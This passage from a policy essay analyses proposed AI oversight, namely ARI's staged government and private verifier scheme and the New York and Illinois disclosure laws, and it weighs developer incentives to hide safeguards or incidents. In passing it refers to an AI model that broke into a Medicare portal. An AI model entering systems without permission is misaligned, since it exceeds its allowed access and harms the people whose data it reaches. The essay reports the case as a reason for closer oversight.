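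Private verifiers would join in stages, once the government had certified that enough competent ones existed. In the second phase, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the developer in every risk area. In the third, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. Only the government could judge whether a framework was good enough, and it would keep doing some examinations itself in every phase. The companies' fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a fixed share of its revenue from one developer.

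Using two verifiers helps expose a lenient one, because a marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. Suppose a serious fault exists, the assigned verifier reports it 80% of the time, and the developer's verifier reports it only 20% of the time. If they work independently, they disagree in 68% of such cases, compared with 32% if the developer's verifier were as strict as the assigned one. Telling leniency from bad luck would take several audits, though, and the comparison can't reveal a fault that both verifiers miss.

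The most obvious objection is that the government may not have enough experts to examine frontier developers. ARI replies that there are only a handful of these developers and that the government could hire examiners using the special pay allowed at national laboratories. It thinks the government would run short of staff time before it ran short of expertise, and would bring in private verifiers for that reason. This is plausible for the first few developers, but the first phase depends completely on the government hiring people the companies also want to hire.

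ARI would treat honest developers better than the state laws do. It would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and it would protect developers that correct their own mistakes in good faith. Companies would also report every three months on how much of their AI research they had automated, and within four business days of a major change.

But the framework could give developers a new reason to hide the safeguards they are able to provide. If one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the government may require it of everyone in the next round, and standards cannot fall below a level of safety already reached. A developer that can provide the safeguard more cheaply than its rivals might welcome this. If its rivals could provide it just as cheaply, the developer would gain nothing and lose the freedom to stop providing it, so it might hide the safeguard. This is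 the ratchet effect again, except that the stricter rule also applies to the developer's rivals.

### Do the laws produce information or only paperwork?

Fryer argues that current AI laws produce paperwork that gives regulators little information. He is largely right about the published documents. According to New York's legislative findings, major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. New York and Illinois both accept a system card in place of the report on a new model and let developers redact trade secrets. For a company like OpenAI, which already publishes system cards, the main change is that a false or missing document can lead to a fine. The laws may still help with developers that publish less.

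The charge is too strong when applied to the confidential reports. Large developers in New York and Illinois will have to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries might cover a model like the one that broke into the Medicare portal. But they contain the developer's own assessment, and neither law requires anyone to test the models independently.

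Employees may tell the state more. Illinois bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on serious safety incidents and report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. If 30 employees know about a hidden incident and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 45%. In the earlier example, a developer would file a confidential report once the chance of discovery exceeded about 20%, so protecting employees could do more than the fine to make reporting worthwhile for the developer. But the Act may not protect an employee who reports something like the Medicare breach, which might be neither a catastrophic danger nor a violation.

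It is too early to measure how much the states will learn. New York's first annual summary of incidents is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If the summaries contain almost no incidents, readers won't know whether the models were safe, the developers didn't look for incidents, or the definition of an incident excluded what they found. The states could remove much of that doubt by requiring confidential reports whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission, even if no one is hurt.
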